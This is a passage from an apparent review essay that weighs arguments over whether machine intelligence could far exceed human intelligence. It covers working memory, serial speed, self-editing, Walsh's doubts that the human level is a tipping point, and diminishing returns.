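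Even if universality were true, it would not prevent a large technological lead. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of mind as we do and could have learned to understand an aeroplane, but they were about nine centuries away from building one. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* accepts that general intelligence is all-or-nothing and still expects machines to surpass people by a wide margin, because they could devote more computing power to general intelligence and use it more consistently. Deutsch answers that people could adopt the same improvements. But Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand a brain, and machines could keep their lead for as long as brains remain hard to expand.

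Universality supports the one-time threshold only if greater understanding would have little practical use. Yudkowsky considers an "end of science" in which human-level thinking is enough to understand every important technology that physics allows. He notes that people can already grasp all the future technologies they can imagine. This is weak evidence, because we couldn't imagine a technology that requires a concept we can't form.

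### The case for headroom

Bensinger's 2023 MIRI essay gives several reasons to expect that a mind could be better at science than humans are. The most interesting is that human working memory is small. People struggle to multiply fairly small numbers in their heads. He imagines a mind that could hold thousands of complicated mathematical structures at once and see directly how they relate. Paper and computers store these structures for us, but we can still examine only a few at a time, so we may miss connections that such a mind would notice immediately.

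He also points out that scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. This could be because of their biases and blind spots, or because such advances look simple only in hindsight. In either case, a mind better at noticing them could discover a lot without new instruments. The unnoticed link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was a small example.

Another reason is that evolution never selected human brains for science, apart from very basic abilities such as telling four objects from five. It would therefore be surprising if they were close to the best possible brains for it. Engineers can train a system for science directly, though this is easier in fields where they can measure success than in open-ended research.

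Software can also use additional hardware. Bensinger notes that current AI systems take far more computing power to train than to run. A company that has trained a system can therefore use the same computers to run a great many copies of it.

Yudkowsky emphasises how many steps a computer can do one after another. Because neurons are so slow, anything a person does in one second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence, although billions of neurons may work at the same time. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about a trillion statements. A computer processor from 2013 could do about a hundred times that many operations in a day. He acknowledges that one multiplication accomplishes much less than one sentence in a conversation, but the comparison suggests how much longer a machine's chains of reasoning could be.

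In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) lists other possible advantages, including uninterrupted work, knowledge of every discipline, and the ability to share ideas in a form richer than language. AI systems already have some of these to a degree. Others are more speculative, such as new senses for reading computer code or a system's ability to edit its own program.

Yudkowsky regards self-editing as an obvious threshold that still lies ahead. A mind that could build itself a suitable way of representing any new problem would be more general than ours in a way that would matter for invention. But a mind with access to its own program may not know how to improve it. Yampolskiy points out that people can already read their own DNA without understanding how it produces their intelligence, and that nobody knows how far above human ability a machine would have to be to do better.

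Bensinger argues that machines have many possible advantages, any one of which could put them far ahead of people, and that they would stay level with people only if all of these advantages failed. This is persuasive if the advantages are independent. But speed, memory and extra copies all provide more thinking, so none of them would help much in a field where progress is limited by experiments. Some may also help little on their own. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, but that alone did not enable them to invent things.

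Removing a human limit could remove a strength that came with it. Griffiths argues that people learn from few examples because their lives are short, and break problems into parts because their brains are small. For instance, researchers have used computers to find solutions of at most 20 moves for every position of a Rubik's cube, but these fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. For an inventor, a compact method that works on new problems may be more useful than a perfect table for one old problem. Griffiths accepts that machines could be superhuman but expects their intelligence to differ in character from human intelligence. The room for improvement above the human level may therefore be large in some kinds of thinking and small in others, as critics of the linear model of intelligence would predict.

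### Is the human level a special point?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point, mainly in answer to people who expect runaway self-improvement soon after machines match us. He places human intelligence on a wide spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. He asks whether a machine would have to overtake an average person or the most intelligent human ever, and sees no reason why anything dramatic should happen at either point. He expects us to learn from AI that our intelligence is nothing special, just as we learned from Copernicus that the universe does not revolve around the Earth and from Darwin that we are little different from apes.

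Some people reply that humans are special because no other animal can design a new intelligence. Walsh says this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since we may not be able to design a machine good enough to start the runaway process. He allows that there may be a tipping point at some other level.

His objection makes it less likely that progress will suddenly speed up at exactly the human level. But if nothing is special about that level, there is also no reason for progress to stop there. The objection therefore conflicts with universality, according to which our ancestors crossed the last threshold of understanding. Egan sees this conflict and says there is a limit to how far science can keep dethroning humans as Copernicus did.

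Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that human intelligence is special because of the *Church–Turing thesis*, which says that a Turing machine can compute exactly those functions that an ideal person with unlimited time and paper could. This reply may help Walsh's side more than his own. If we are special because we can in principle compute anything a machine can, then a machine can't surpass us in that respect, and its advantage must come from speed, memory or better concepts.

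Walsh doubts that speed is enough. He says a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a reasonable objection, but people, unlike dogs, can already do science, and extra speed helps a mind much more if it can already make progress on the problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Walsh's arguments far from conclusive, partly because machines might also have better ways of representing problems.

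Walsh also warns that each improvement may be only half as large as the last, as in Chalmers's example of intelligence levelling off. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on. That is true, but the series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20, so growth of this kind could be almost impossible to distinguish from levelling off.

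Walsh himself expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, and equally little reason to think that those limits are far above us. His argument is therefore compatible with machines that invent more than people do, but it does not support the idea that they would invent vastly more.

Technology may not increase with intelligence along a single smooth curve. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggests that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth relationships, and that we imagine one smooth curve only because we don't know the details. If so, we can't use the steepness of the rise between chimpanzees and humans in the formula for premise 4. A machine slightly more intelligent than we are might invent only a little more, unless it crossed another threshold, in which case it might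 invent enormously more. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold or how far above us it would be.
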